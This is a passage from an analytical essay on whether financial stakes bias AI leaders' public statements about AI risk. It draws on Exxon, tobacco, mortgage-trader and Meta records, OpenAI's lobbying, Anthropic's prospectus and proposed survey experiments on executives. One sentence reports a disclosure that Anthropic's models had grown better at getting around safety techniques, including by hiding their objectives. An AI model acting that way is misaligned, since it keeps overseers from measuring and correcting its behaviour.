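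Musk's ownership of xAI could explain the timing of the letter, since a pause would have given a newcomer time to catch up, but it explains his later positions less well. He supported SB 1047 when it would have covered xAI, and he welcomed Amodei's proposal in 2026. By then SpaceX had bought xAI and was preparing to sell shares, as Small (2026) reported in *Half of Elon Musk's xAI Founding Team Has Now Left the Company*. A slowdown could lower the price of those shares, but it could also help xAI if it held back the leading companies. The clearest change in Musk's record is in how he responds to the danger, from funding a nonprofit to work on AI to owning one of the companies in the race.

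LeCun has been just as consistent on the other side. He dismissed fears of an AI takeover when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, and continued to after leaving to found his own company. His new stake cannot have created his view, but comparing the two jobs is a poor test because both gave him reason to want the danger to be small. A better starting point would be his opinion before Facebook hired him in 2013, when he was a full-time professor and few people were asking AI researchers about extinction.

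### When the stake ends

If a stake was suppressing a person's worry about AI, that worry should rise after the stake ends. Several well-known people have left AI companies and warned about the technology, but in the clearest cases they were worried before they left.

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that recent models had convinced him that AI might overtake people much sooner than he had thought. He left Google that spring, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on the company. His departure changed what he felt free to say, so an analyst who had coded only his public statements would have seen a sudden jump in concern and might have concluded that Google had biased his beliefs.

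Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. Alexander quotes his later estimate of a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Christiano was already working on MIRI's technical problems in 2013, so his concern predates both his job at OpenAI and his departure. Without an estimate from his time there, we can't tell whether leaving increased his concern. He also exchanged one stake for another, since his nonprofit would have less to do if alignment turned out to be easy.

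Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon both put money at risk. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though Alexander reports that this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation.

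These sacrifices are good evidence that both men are sincere, though not that either is right. Shares may be easier to give up for someone who expects AI to kill everyone, but only if he really believes it. Some possible rewards also remained, since Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views and Kokotajlo started a nonprofit that warns about AI. Both left because of what they already believed, so their cases cannot show how the stake had affected their beliefs.

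Departures can also make a company look biased when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 30 of 100 employees are worried about AI risk, and 20 of them leave along with 10 colleagues who aren't worried. Two-thirds of the people who left are worried, compared with one in seven of those who stayed. The public will probably hear only from the worried people who left, because an engineer who leaves for a better salary and still thinks AI is safe has no reason to say so publicly.

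For a fair test, the stake has to end for a reason unrelated to the person's views, such as when a company closes a whole department or its shares become worthless. If the stake had been suppressing worry, the people who lost it should become more worried over the next year than similar colleagues who kept theirs. Resentment could produce the same result, so a researcher would also need to check whether those who lost the stake had become more critical of the company on subjects unrelated to safety.

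### Worry that came before the company

Alexander argues that AI company leaders' business interests cannot explain their warnings, because the leaders were worried before the companies existed. Altman described human extinction before OpenAI existed, and Amodei was debating it when he was still a biophysicist. This timing at least refutes the cruder theory that they invented the danger to sell a product.

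The two cases are less independent than they look. At the end of his 2015 post, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, "especially Dario" Amodei. Two of the others, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, had also taken part in the 2013 meeting. The early records therefore show one small circle discussing the same arguments. That does not make the arguments wrong, but an observer should not count the two men's agreement as two independent judgments.

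A leader's early worry also cannot explain why the worry grew later. Amodei disputed Yudkowsky's examples in 2013, described a tail risk in 2017, and feared in 2026 that AI agents could take over the internet within a year. His stake in Anthropic cannot have caused the first two views, but it could have contributed to the increase since then. New capabilities may well explain all of that increase, but the fact that he was worried before he had the stake does not show that they do.

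Alexander's argument is weakest for the belief that one's own company should build the technology. In his 2015 posts, Altman asked governments to control the development of superhuman AI and did not propose developing it himself. After co-founding OpenAI, he argued in an interview republished by the Future of Life Institute that many AIs would keep an occasional bad actor in check. In a later post on OpenAI's site, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, "so we have to get it right". Both arguments may be correct, but they also justify having a company like OpenAI.

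Amodei's statements changed in a similar way. In 2013 he talked about persuading academics to work on safety. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he described the organisation's view that people have to be at the forefront of AI to work on its safety. He later co-founded Anthropic, which depends on the same idea. The idea is reasonable, because someone who is worried about AI but has no laboratory cannot test the most advanced models or decide when to release them. But every founder of a safety-minded AI company also needs to believe it, so the belief tends to appear around the time the company is founded.

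For that reason, we cannot use dates alone to distinguish selection from self-persuasion. Altman and Amodei may have founded companies because they already believed that careful people should lead, or they may have become surer of it while recruiting staff and raising money. Their opinion of each other is slightly more informative. In 2015 they were close enough for Altman to single Amodei out for thanks, but by 2026, in Cowen's account, each believed the other could not be trusted with very powerful AI. In between, they had worked together at OpenAI, where Alexander describes years of bitter disputes over safety and business, so each had some evidence for his distrust. That evidence could justify Amodei in thinking that Altman should not lead, but Amodei would need other evidence to conclude that Anthropic should.

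## Checking public statements against private records and spending

Private records can sometimes show whether a leader believed their own public statements, because people seldom write internal memos or buy houses to impress the public. The dates of the statements cannot show this. If a leader privately thought a danger was serious while denying it in public, the denial was strategic. If the private and public views match, and both were wrong in the direction that suited the leader, motivated reasoning is one possible explanation, along with selection and honest error.

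Analysts can tell that a view was wrong only once they know what happened afterwards. They can now compare old climate forecasts with the temperatures that followed, and they know that the American housing boom ended in a crash. Nobody yet knows whether Dario Amodei is too alarmed about AI or Jensen Huang too relaxed. If either man's private records matched his speeches, that would suggest he was sincere, but not that he was biased or right.

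The analyst also has to ask whose belief a record reflects. A company's researcher may write a worrying memo that the chief executive never reads, or reads and sincerely rejects.

### Oil and tobacco companies

In 2015 journalists revealed that scientists at the oil company Exxon had been warning its managers about global warming since at least 1977. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked how good the company's science was. They found 16 temperature forecasts in 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers, all reported by the company's scientists between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models the scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academic partners.

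The researchers compared each forecast with the warming that followed, up to 2019 or the forecast's last year. Ten of the 16 matched it within the margin of error. Some of the misses came from wrong guesses about how much carbon dioxide people would emit. When the researchers adjusted for this, 12 matched.

They also gave each forecast a skill score, which compares its error with the error of assuming no warming at all:

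skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of assuming no change)

Suppose a scientist forecasts warming of 0.20°C per decade and temperatures rise by 0.18°C. Her error is 0.02°C, and a forecast of no change would have been off by 0.18°C, so her skill is about 89%. The company's forecasts had an average skill of 67%, compared with 69% for 18 forecasts by academic and government scientists. Average predicted warming was also nearly the same, at 0.20°C per decade for the company and 0.19°C for the academic and government scientists.

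In public, the company's leaders described the science very differently.

| Question | What company scientists reported | What the company said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Can climate models be trusted? | Forecasts about as accurate as those of independent scientists | Chief executive Lee Raymond, 1999: the models were "completely unproven" |
| When will human-caused warming be detectable? | Around 2000, give or take five years | 2004: uncertainty still limited any judgement of the human role |
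| How much worse is 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than 450? | About 1.3°C more warming, in a 1982 forecast | Chief executive Rex Tillerson, 2015: "the models simply are not that good" |

This is strong evidence that the company understood the danger, but weaker evidence about what Raymond believed. The internal memos with forecasts date from 1977 to 1985, and by 1999 he could have persuaded himself that the models were bad. Supran and colleagues show that warnings reached senior people. A scientist briefed Exxon's management committee in 1977, and a 1982 briefing circulated widely among managers. The best evidence of strategy is a 1988 memo that proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. A company that plans this is choosing its words for their effect, though some of the people who say them may come to believe them.

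Two of the three researchers have supported campaigns to sell off fossil fuel shares and have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. They therefore have their own stake, but it matters less here because anyone can check the forecasts against the temperature record.

The tobacco industry's internal documents, which lawsuits forced into the open in the 1990s, also show what some insiders privately accepted, but not what each executive believed. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote that the company was in the business of selling "an addictive drug". In 1994 the chief executives of Brown & Williamson and six other tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Statements of belief are hard to disprove, and prosecutors who investigated the executives for perjury brought no charges.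 But in 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades.

### Wall Street managers and their own homes

Large personal purchases are harder to fake than memos, which can be written with a reader in mind. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used such purchases to test whether people who traded mortgages saw the housing crash coming.

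The researchers drew 400 securitisation managers, mostly from the middle ranks, from the attendee list of an industry conference in January 2006. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned large bonuses. The researchers matched the lawyers to the managers by age and location, and used public records to find which homes each person in the three groups had bought and sold.

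They looked for foresight in four places:

- whether the managers sold homes in 2004–2006, before the crash
- whether they at least avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones
- whether their property dealings as a whole turned out better than other people's
- whether they spent cautiously relative to their incomes, as people would who expected their bonuses to end

The table adds up the yearly rates for 2004, 2005 and 2006.

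| Group | Second homes bought and moves to more expensive homes, per 100 homeowners | Homes sold without a replacement, per 100 homeowners |
|---|---|---|
| Securitisation managers | 29 | 9 |
| Stock analysts | 22 | 13 |
| Lawyers | 20 | 11 |

The managers bought more and sold less, the opposite of what people expecting a crash would do. The differences in sales are small enough to be due to chance, but in 2005 the managers clearly bought more than the analysts, even after adjusting for age and the number of homes already owned. The gap in buying was larger in Southern California, where the boom was more extreme, than around New York. The managers did significantly worse on property than the other two groups, and there was little sign that they had spent cautiously.

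This makes it hard to argue that the typical manager knew a crash was coming and sold mortgages anyway, but it leaves several explanations for the mistake. Cheng and colleagues say that their tests cannot show why the managers were unaware, and that even a rational reading of the information they had might not have revealed the bubble. Selection may also explain it. In a preliminary draft from 2012, Cheng and colleagues reported that property lawyers had done better with their own homes than the securitisation managers. If that is right, some people close to the housing market judged it better than the managers did, though property lawyers also earned money from the boom.

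The researchers could not see whether managers had bet against housing in some other way, although such bets were difficult to make. The managers were also not subprime borrowers, so their homes are weak evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. In emails from later lawsuits, some people in the business called mortgage products garbage. A trader could have known that a particular loan was bad and still believed that house prices in general would keep rising.

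Exxon's records point to concealment, while the securitisation managers' homes point to mistaken belief. A rule that forces companies to publish what they know would therefore have helped with Exxon, but much less with the managers, who were not hiding anything.

### Meta's research on its users

Technology companies have similar internal records about social media. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal slides from Facebook, now Meta, which a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In March 2021, before the leak, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that research showed social apps could have positive effects on mental health.

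The two statements can both be true. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image problems, and that on 11 other issues, such as loneliness, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt. But Zuckerberg had picked out the good news, which people can do deliberately or because they remember good news better than bad.

A second case comes from a lawsuit that American school districts brought against Meta and other companies. According to a court filing Reuters reported in November 2025, Meta's researchers ran a study in 2020, called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness than before. Meta ended the project and, the filing alleges, concluded internally that the "existing media narrative" had tainted the results. A Meta spokesman said the company had stopped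 the study because its method was flawed.

The objection to Project Mercury is reasonable, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and say that they do. But people also look for such objections when they dislike a result, as did the students who retested themselves after bad medical news. To test whether Meta's doubts were selective, an analyst could check how it treated studies of the same design that came out in its favour. If it accepted them without worrying about what participants had read, its doubts about Project Mercury were selective. That still wouldn't show whether the executives were fooling the public or themselves. The quoted documents may also give a partial picture, because lawyers for the school districts chose them.

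### OpenAI's emails, notes and lobbying

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public some private messages from the company's founders. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He added that the new laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation".

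Altman therefore supported regulation both publicly and privately in 2015, which counts against the idea that his blog posts that spring were for show. But he also had a reason to support it in the email, because he wanted Musk's backing and Musk had publicly called for oversight of AI the year before. The email also shows that Altman was arguing for a laboratory of his own within about three months of asking governments to control the technology.

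Private notes by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, are more awkward for the company. In 2017, when the founders were debating whether to turn the nonprofit into a business, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that it would be a lie to say they were committed to the nonprofit and then convert it a few months later. OpenAI replied that Musk's side had quoted the notes selectively. The notes are good evidence of a financial motive, but they do not show what Brockman thought about the dangers of AI, or that the motive changed his beliefs about them.

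Page Hedley presented OpenAI's executives with a plan for a coalition of laboratories to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. According to the April 2026 New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that Brockman did not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that warned of a competitive race without time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with another careful project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. If Hedley's memory is accurate, at least one OpenAI leader had been much more interested in winning than the charter suggests. But Hedley was describing a meeting from about nine years earlier, at which his own proposal got a poor reception. Brockman could also have worried about an arms race and thought the safest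 way through it was for OpenAI to win.

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe allows a more direct comparison because it concerned a particular rule. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate to require licences, TIME published a document that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022. The EU was then drafting its AI Act, which places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that only some uses of general-purpose models such as GPT-3 were high-risk, not the models themselves. It told TIME that it had supplied the document at policymakers' request.

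The public and private positions do not contradict each other, although many readers took the private document as proof that the public calls for regulation were insincere. Altman had told the senators that licences were meant for far more powerful models. Both positions did suit OpenAI, since the rule he requested would have applied mainly to future systems, while the one his company resisted would have imposed costs on a product it was already selling. But someone who sincerely thought GPT-3 was harmless and its successors dangerous would have taken the same two positions. The private document shows which costs OpenAI was unwilling to bear at the time, which the Senate testimony did not.

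### What companies tell investors

A speech that exaggerates or plays down a danger rarely has legal consequences. But under American law, investors can sue if a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public, contains a serious misstatement or leaves out something important. Companies therefore have a reason to list every danger they can think of, so leaving out a warning would be more surprising than including one. A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that executives are worried, because their lawyers may have insisted on it.

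Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. The filing runs to 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, which quoted Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, as saying that long lists of risks are common. Some of the filing's contents are less common. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern the company acknowledged was shared by people who work there. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which may make it less able to measure whether they behave as intended. It warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

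Amodei in his speeches and Anthropic in its legal disclosures therefore both say that the danger exists, but they seem to differ in emphasis. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the problem of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary technical one. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal company.

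If he is right, this counts against the theory that the warnings are a sales pitch to investors, because a company that believed fear sold shares would have emphasized it more in its prospectus. The difference would also suggest that Anthropic adjusts its tone to its audience, which is a mild form of strategic communication, though lawyers' habits could explain part of it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing had little about risks to everyone else, but a prospectus exists to inform investors, and most people a catastrophe would hurt own no shares.

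The filing is most revealing on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants the law to limit. As Mowshowitz reads it, recursive self-improvement is also the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also understood the filing to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A leader can, without contradiction, want a rule that binds everyone and plan for a world without it. Still, someone who heard only the calls for restraint would not have known how much Anthropic depends on recursive self-improvement. That dependence also makes Amodei's request look more damaging to his own interests, unless the rule would hold back rivals who were about to overtake Anthropic.

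The warnings did not put investors off, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares, priced at $83, opened at $111.50 on 19 November, and that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. This does not show that the warnings helped, since nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them.

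Outsiders cannot yet make the same comparison for OpenAI, because its draft prospectus is confidential until the company publishes it. News of the draft came on 8 June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The company said then that it had not decided on timing, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*.

Companies that were already listed have said much less about AI risk. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied which of 24 AI risks large companies acknowledge in public. They examined the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random 100 of the next 900, using annual reports and other public documents collected mainly in early 2026. Of the largest 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, and the estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62%.

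The researchers had asked 272 specialists to rate how severe each risk was, and found no clear relationship between a risk's rating and whether companies acknowledged it. Thirteen of the largest 100 companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two acknowledged that AI systems might act against human goals. None of the 100 mentioned that AI could concentrate power in the hands of those who control it, or that a race between developers could make them careless.

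Silence about those last two risks is convenient for companies that are racing and might end up with the power. But Saeri and colleagues measured only public statements, so they cannot tell whether executives were hiding a worry or did not have one. Discrimination is also already covered by laws and lawsuits, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to mention it. The sample also left out developers that were not listed on a stock exchange at the time, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus does tell investors about concentrated power, a risk that none of the 100 large companies acknowledged.

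### Whether spending reveals belief

Tyler Cowen suggested judging AI leaders by their investment in computing power, which kept rising while they talked of slowing down. As in the study of Wall Street homes, when people's spending contradicts their statements, the spending may reflect what they believe. Mowshowitz estimated that Anthropic had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, with $131 billion in hand. Those commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate, though revenue was growing fast.

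Spending on this scale is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect AI to become far more capable and valuable, but poor evidence that they think AI is safe, because a worried company in a race would keep investing too. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if every developer races, 9.5% if one stops alone and 5% if all slow down. A leader who accepts these figures could decide that stopping alone would ruin her company and barely reduce the risk, and still campaign for a limit on all developers.

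How little the spending reveals can be put in numbers. Suppose that 90% of worried leaders in a race would keep raising their spending, and 99% of relaxed ones would. An observer who thought a leader equally likely to be either, and who then saw her spending rise, should lower the probability that she is worried from 50% to about 48%:

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 0.48

If she cut her spending instead, the probability would rise to about 91%:

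0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 0.91

An observer can therefore learn a good deal from Cowen's test when a company holds back to its own detriment, but almost nothing when it carries on. OpenAI's statement in September that it had paused training of its most advanced models is the more useful kind of evidence, and its strength depends on how long the pause lasted and how much OpenAI gave up.

The 9.5% is also a weak point in the reply to Cowen. A leader who wants to keep building has a motive to believe that her restraint would achieve nothing. If stopping alone would cut the risk to 7%, perhaps because rivals would feel less pressure or governments would take notice, her reason for carrying on is much weaker. She may be sincere about the danger but biased about what she could do to reduce it. Her spending would look the same whether or not she was biased, so an analyst would have to ask what evidence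 she has that stopping alone would achieve so little, and whether anyone in the company has argued that it would achieve more.

Large spending commitments can also shape leaders' later beliefs. A company that has promised to pay for years of computing power loses more from a slowdown, so its leaders have more reason to believe the dangers are manageable. Observers could check whether Anthropic's computing contracts let it withdraw if governments impose the limits Amodei has requested. A leader who expected or wanted those limits would have reason to pay for such a clause.

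Executives' personal financial decisions would be the closest match to the housing study. Now that Anthropic is listed, its senior executives must report their share sales. But Cheng and colleagues preferred homes to company shares as a guide to belief, because loyalty affects whether people sell their employer's stock. A sale would also remove only part of a founder's stake in Anthropic, since Dario Amodei could sell all his ordinary shares and keep his part in the founders' joint voting power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company controlled by the seven founders, which holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders but no right to profits.

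Personal finances are weak evidence of whether an executive expects AI to cause human extinction. A manager who foresaw the housing crash could sell his second home and keep the proceeds, but no purchase pays off after extinction. An executive who expected extinction might spend more, but so might one who expected AI to make everybody rich.

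## Running an experiment on executives

An executive's emails and share sales show what she believed while she had a stake, but not what she would have believed without one. An experiment can come closer to showing that, at least for groups. If researchers choose at random which executives read about a costly rule, those who read about it and those who don't will be alike on average in politics, knowledge and temperament. If the two groups then differ greatly in how dangerous they think AI is, the reading probably caused the difference.

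### Managers who read about AI regulation

The nearest existing experiment took place in August 2019, when Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues showed American managers different texts about AI regulation (*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, 2022). According to the team's earlier working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), the 1,245 managers worked in healthcare, retail or transport, at businesses with at least 50 employees. About 15% were chief executives or other top executives, and another 16% were owners or partners.

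All the managers read that early adopters of AI were starting to profit from it. The control group then read that businesses would have to think about strategy and about issues such as bias, safety and privacy. The other four groups read about a law or a regulator instead. Afterwards the managers said how many business processes they would use AI in over the following year, from none to ten or more, and how important they considered five ethical issues. The average number of processes was 3.4.

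| Text | Change in number of processes | Issues that managers rated significantly more important |
|---|---|---|
| A proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, with duties to disclose how a company uses AI | −0.55 (16%) | Safety |
| The plans of the industry's own regulator | −0.39 (11%), possibly chance | Safety, transparency |
| Existing law, such as liability for negligence | −0.62 (18%) | Safety, privacy |
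| California's data privacy law | −0.44 (13%) | Safety, privacy |

The rise in concern is the opposite of what solution aversion predicts. If managers doubted a problem because they disliked the remedy, as Campbell and Kay's Republicans seemed to, news of regulation should have made them less concerned about safety. Their concern rose even though their plans to use less AI show that they saw regulation as a burden.

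However, the texts may simply have drawn managers' attention to the issues. Mentioning safety was not enough by itself, since the control text did that too, but managers who read that a government agency cares about an issue have more reason to think about it. The results for transport managers support this explanation. Their text described a lenient regulator that preferred voluntary guidance and wanted to remove barriers to self-driving cars, but it also mentioned safety standards. Concern about safety rose more among these managers than among healthcare or retail managers who read about their own regulators, although the transport sample was small. The reminder about existing law also reduced planned use of AI at least as much as the proposed Act did, even though it changed nobody's legal position.

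The question about importance also doesn't show whether managers thought accidents had become more likely. A manager may call safety important just because an accident would now bring a fine. The experiment did not measure how likely managers thought accidents were.

In one result that went the other way, retail managers who read about the proposed Act rated privacy as less important than the control group did. Lee and colleagues suggest that clear rules reassured them. But this was the only significant fall in 60 comparisons by industry, and chance alone would produce one or two such falls.

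The experiment also could not show whether being subject to a rule mattered. The proposed Act covered companies with revenue of at least $50 million or data on more than a million consumers, but the experiment's text did not mention these limits. Managers at companies with revenue below $10 million cut their plans the most, although the Act would probably have exempted most of these companies. In their Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers also pointed out that they had measured what managers intended to do, not what they did.

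### How Germans read evidence about AI

*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,692 and 2,464 German adults, on whether people's views distort how they read plain numbers. Participants first answered questions about AI and its regulation, then saw a small table of results and chose which of two systems had done better.

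In one table, 348 people were satisfied and 98 dissatisfied with how clerks had handled their parking permits, while 202 were satisfied and 41 dissatisfied with an AI system. The clerks had more satisfied customers, but the AI had the higher satisfaction rate, at 83% against 78%. Other participants saw the numbers swapped, so that the clerks had the higher rate. For a control group, the researchers replaced the clerks and the AI with "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". The other tables compared self-driving cars with ordinary ones, and an AI program with psychiatrists at predicting which prisoners would reoffend.

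People's general feelings about AI affected their answers in all three cases. In the parking permit case, people whose feelings strongly favoured the right answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who saw neutral labels, and those whose feelings strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. Views on regulation had a clear effect only in the prisoner case, where people were up to 15 points less likely to choose a right answer that did not suit their view.

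Hemesath and Tepe call this motivated reasoning, but they did not randomise people's views, so prior beliefs could explain the mistakes just as well as wishes could.

Two features of the design are still worth copying. First, it asks a question with a correct answer, such as whether 78% is more than 83%, whereas a leader can defend almost any estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Second, the control group saw the same numbers under neutral labels, which let the researchers separate bias from poor arithmetic. A version for executives could show serious incidents at licensed and unlicensed developers, with "Group A" and "Group B" as the neutral labels. If leaders who would need a licence misread the table mainly when the licensed developers did better, self-interest would be a plausible explanation.

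### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have measured technology leaders' beliefs about AI risk while varying the threat of regulation. In the closest study, *Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, Weisstanner and van Kersbergen (2025) gave managers of Danish firms information about AI's economic consequences and its regulation. Some of the information made managers express more concern about AI, but their policy preferences did not change significantly. Managers of firms with a lot of AI experience were more likely both to oppose regulation and to express concern. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who dislike regulation deny the problem it addresses, though the information was not designed to test that idea.

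Other researchers have studied the reverse question of whether perceived risk affects support for regulation. In *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, Abendroth-Dias described different AI risks to 1,310 people, including policymakers, regulators and lobbyists, and then measured their support for rules. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko gave people information about how technology would affect work. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) found in *Beliefs about Bots* that information about automation made German tax advisers think their work was easier to automate, but the study did not vary regulation.

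The missing test could work as follows.

1. Researchers draw a random sample of founders and chief executives of technology companies. From public records, they sort the companies into those that a licensing law for AI would cover (exposed) and those that it would not (unexposed), such as most makers of accounting software.
2. The leaders estimate several risks, including the chance that AI agents will cause at least $1 billion of damage within a year.
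3. A few weeks later, all of them read the same page of real evidence about the danger.
4. Each then reads about one remedy, chosen by chance: a licence that developers must obtain before releasing a model, a voluntary standard, or a subsidy for safety work.
5. They estimate the risks again.

The texts should be equally long and mention the danger equally often, to avoid the attention problem in the managers experiment. A proposed remedy, such as licences, may also suggest to participants that somebody thinks the danger is serious. The researchers can largely prevent this by truthfully telling participants that their proposal was chosen at random from several.

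The voluntary standard is the baseline because it costs little. A licence gives an exposed leader a reason to play down the danger, and a subsidy gives her a reason to play it up. If the experiment compared only those two, a gap between leaders' estimates would not show which policy had caused it. The table shows how to interpret the estimates of leaders who read about a licence, compared with the estimates of those who read about the voluntary standard.

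| Exposed leaders' estimates | Unexposed leaders' estimates | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | About the same | Counts for motivated reasoning caused by the company's stake |
| Lower | Lower by as much | Counts for solution aversion, but from a general dislike of regulation |
| About the same | About the same | Counts against any effect large enough for the study to detect |
| Higher | About the same | Counts against playing danger down, and for playing it up if the researchers had predicted that these companies would gain from licences |

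Exposed and unexposed leaders will also differ in other ways, such as how much they know about AI. A variant avoids this problem by assigning exposure at random. Every leader reads about the same licensing law, but the version she reads is randomly chosen to cover or exempt companies of her size. If leaders whose companies need a licence then see less danger than those whose companies are exempt, neither knowledge of AI nor a general dislike of licences can easily explain the gap.

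Both designs share the weakness that reading a paragraph does not change anyone's actual stake. A leader may not feel threatened by a proposal in a survey, so finding no difference would not rule out motivated reasoning among leaders who face a real bill. The researchers could make the threat more real by promising to send the results to legislators, but that would also give leaders a reason to answer strategically.

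### Paying for accurate answers

A leader who thinks the danger is serious may say that it is small, especially after reading about a licence. Payment for accuracy gives her a reason to report what she believes. Suppose she reports a probability p that something will happen by a certain date. Let x be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The researchers then pay her

S × [1 − (x − p)²]

where S is the largest possible payment. If she believes the probability is q, reporting something else costs her S × (q − p)² on average, so she earns most by reporting q.

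Small lies cost little. With $100 at stake, a leader who believes 30% and reports 20% gives up an average of $1. With $10,000 at stake she gives up only $100, and most of the founders in the 2017 survey were millionaires. The researchers could add a reward that money can't easily buy, such as a private report on how her forecasts compared with other leaders'.

The paid questions could include how many serious incidents a public database will record in the next six months. They should exclude incidents at the leader's own company, because she might be able to influence whether anyone reports them. The researchers would also ask about extinction, but without payment.

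Paying a random half of the leaders would help to interpret the results. If a gap between the remedies appears among unpaid leaders but not among paid ones, the unpaid leaders were probably shading their answers or not thinking hard. If the gap also appears among paid leaders, it is more likely to reflect their sincere beliefs, though a leader who cares much more about the law than about the reward could still shade her answers.

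### Guarded answers and missing ones

Payment is a weak incentive for a leader who worries that her answers will leak and be used in a lawsuit. An outside firm could hold the names and make the payments, so the researchers never know who gave which answer.

A coin can give more protection. Each leader tosses one in private. If it lands heads, she answers "yes" whatever she thinks, and if it lands tails, she answers truthfully whether she puts the risk above 10%. Nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means, but if 75% of a group say "yes", the researchers can work out that about half of them believe it:

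2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.50

Collecting answers this way requires about three times as many participants, and the researchers cannot pay leaders for the accuracy of those answers.

Many leaders will not reply. If they decline before being randomly assigned a remedy, the comparison between remedies stays fair, but it applies only to the kind of leader who answers surveys. Leaders of the most exposed companies may be missing because their lawyers advise against taking part. Some leaders may hand the survey to a communications officer. An invitation that mentions neither risk nor regulation would at least avoid attracting people with strong views on them.

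Leaders who quit after reading about the remedy distort the result more. Suppose 400 leaders read about a licence, and this actually lowers the share who see a serious danger from 50% to 40%, leaving 160 worried and 240 relaxed. If 40 of the relaxed leaders find the proposal so annoying that they close the survey, 160 of the remaining 360 are worried, or 44%. The measured fall is then less than 6 points instead of 10. The researchers should therefore report how many people quit in each group, and use the first round of estimates to check whether those who quit were unusually relaxed.

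Pre-registration limits researchers' room for bias. Before collecting data, they publish their predictions, their measures and their rules for excluding answers. Here they should also publish which companies are exposed and which of those they expect to gain from a licence. Otherwise they could move companies between groups until a pattern appeared. The plan also has to cover problems that may arise. Hemesath and Tepe pre-registered their studies, but their questions about regulation did not measure one consistent attitude, so they relied on a single question. With a different question, the results were noticeably stronger.

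A pilot can catch such problems. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) piloted their experiment for *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* on about 300 managers. The control group watched a video on the history of AI. The researchers then replaced it with neutral facts about AI companies, in case the video was changing beliefs about productivity. For the main study, they recruited 2,000 American and British managers in two days, mostly through an online panel. Researchers who want to study founders and chief executives would have to find and invite them one by one.

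### How many leaders it would take

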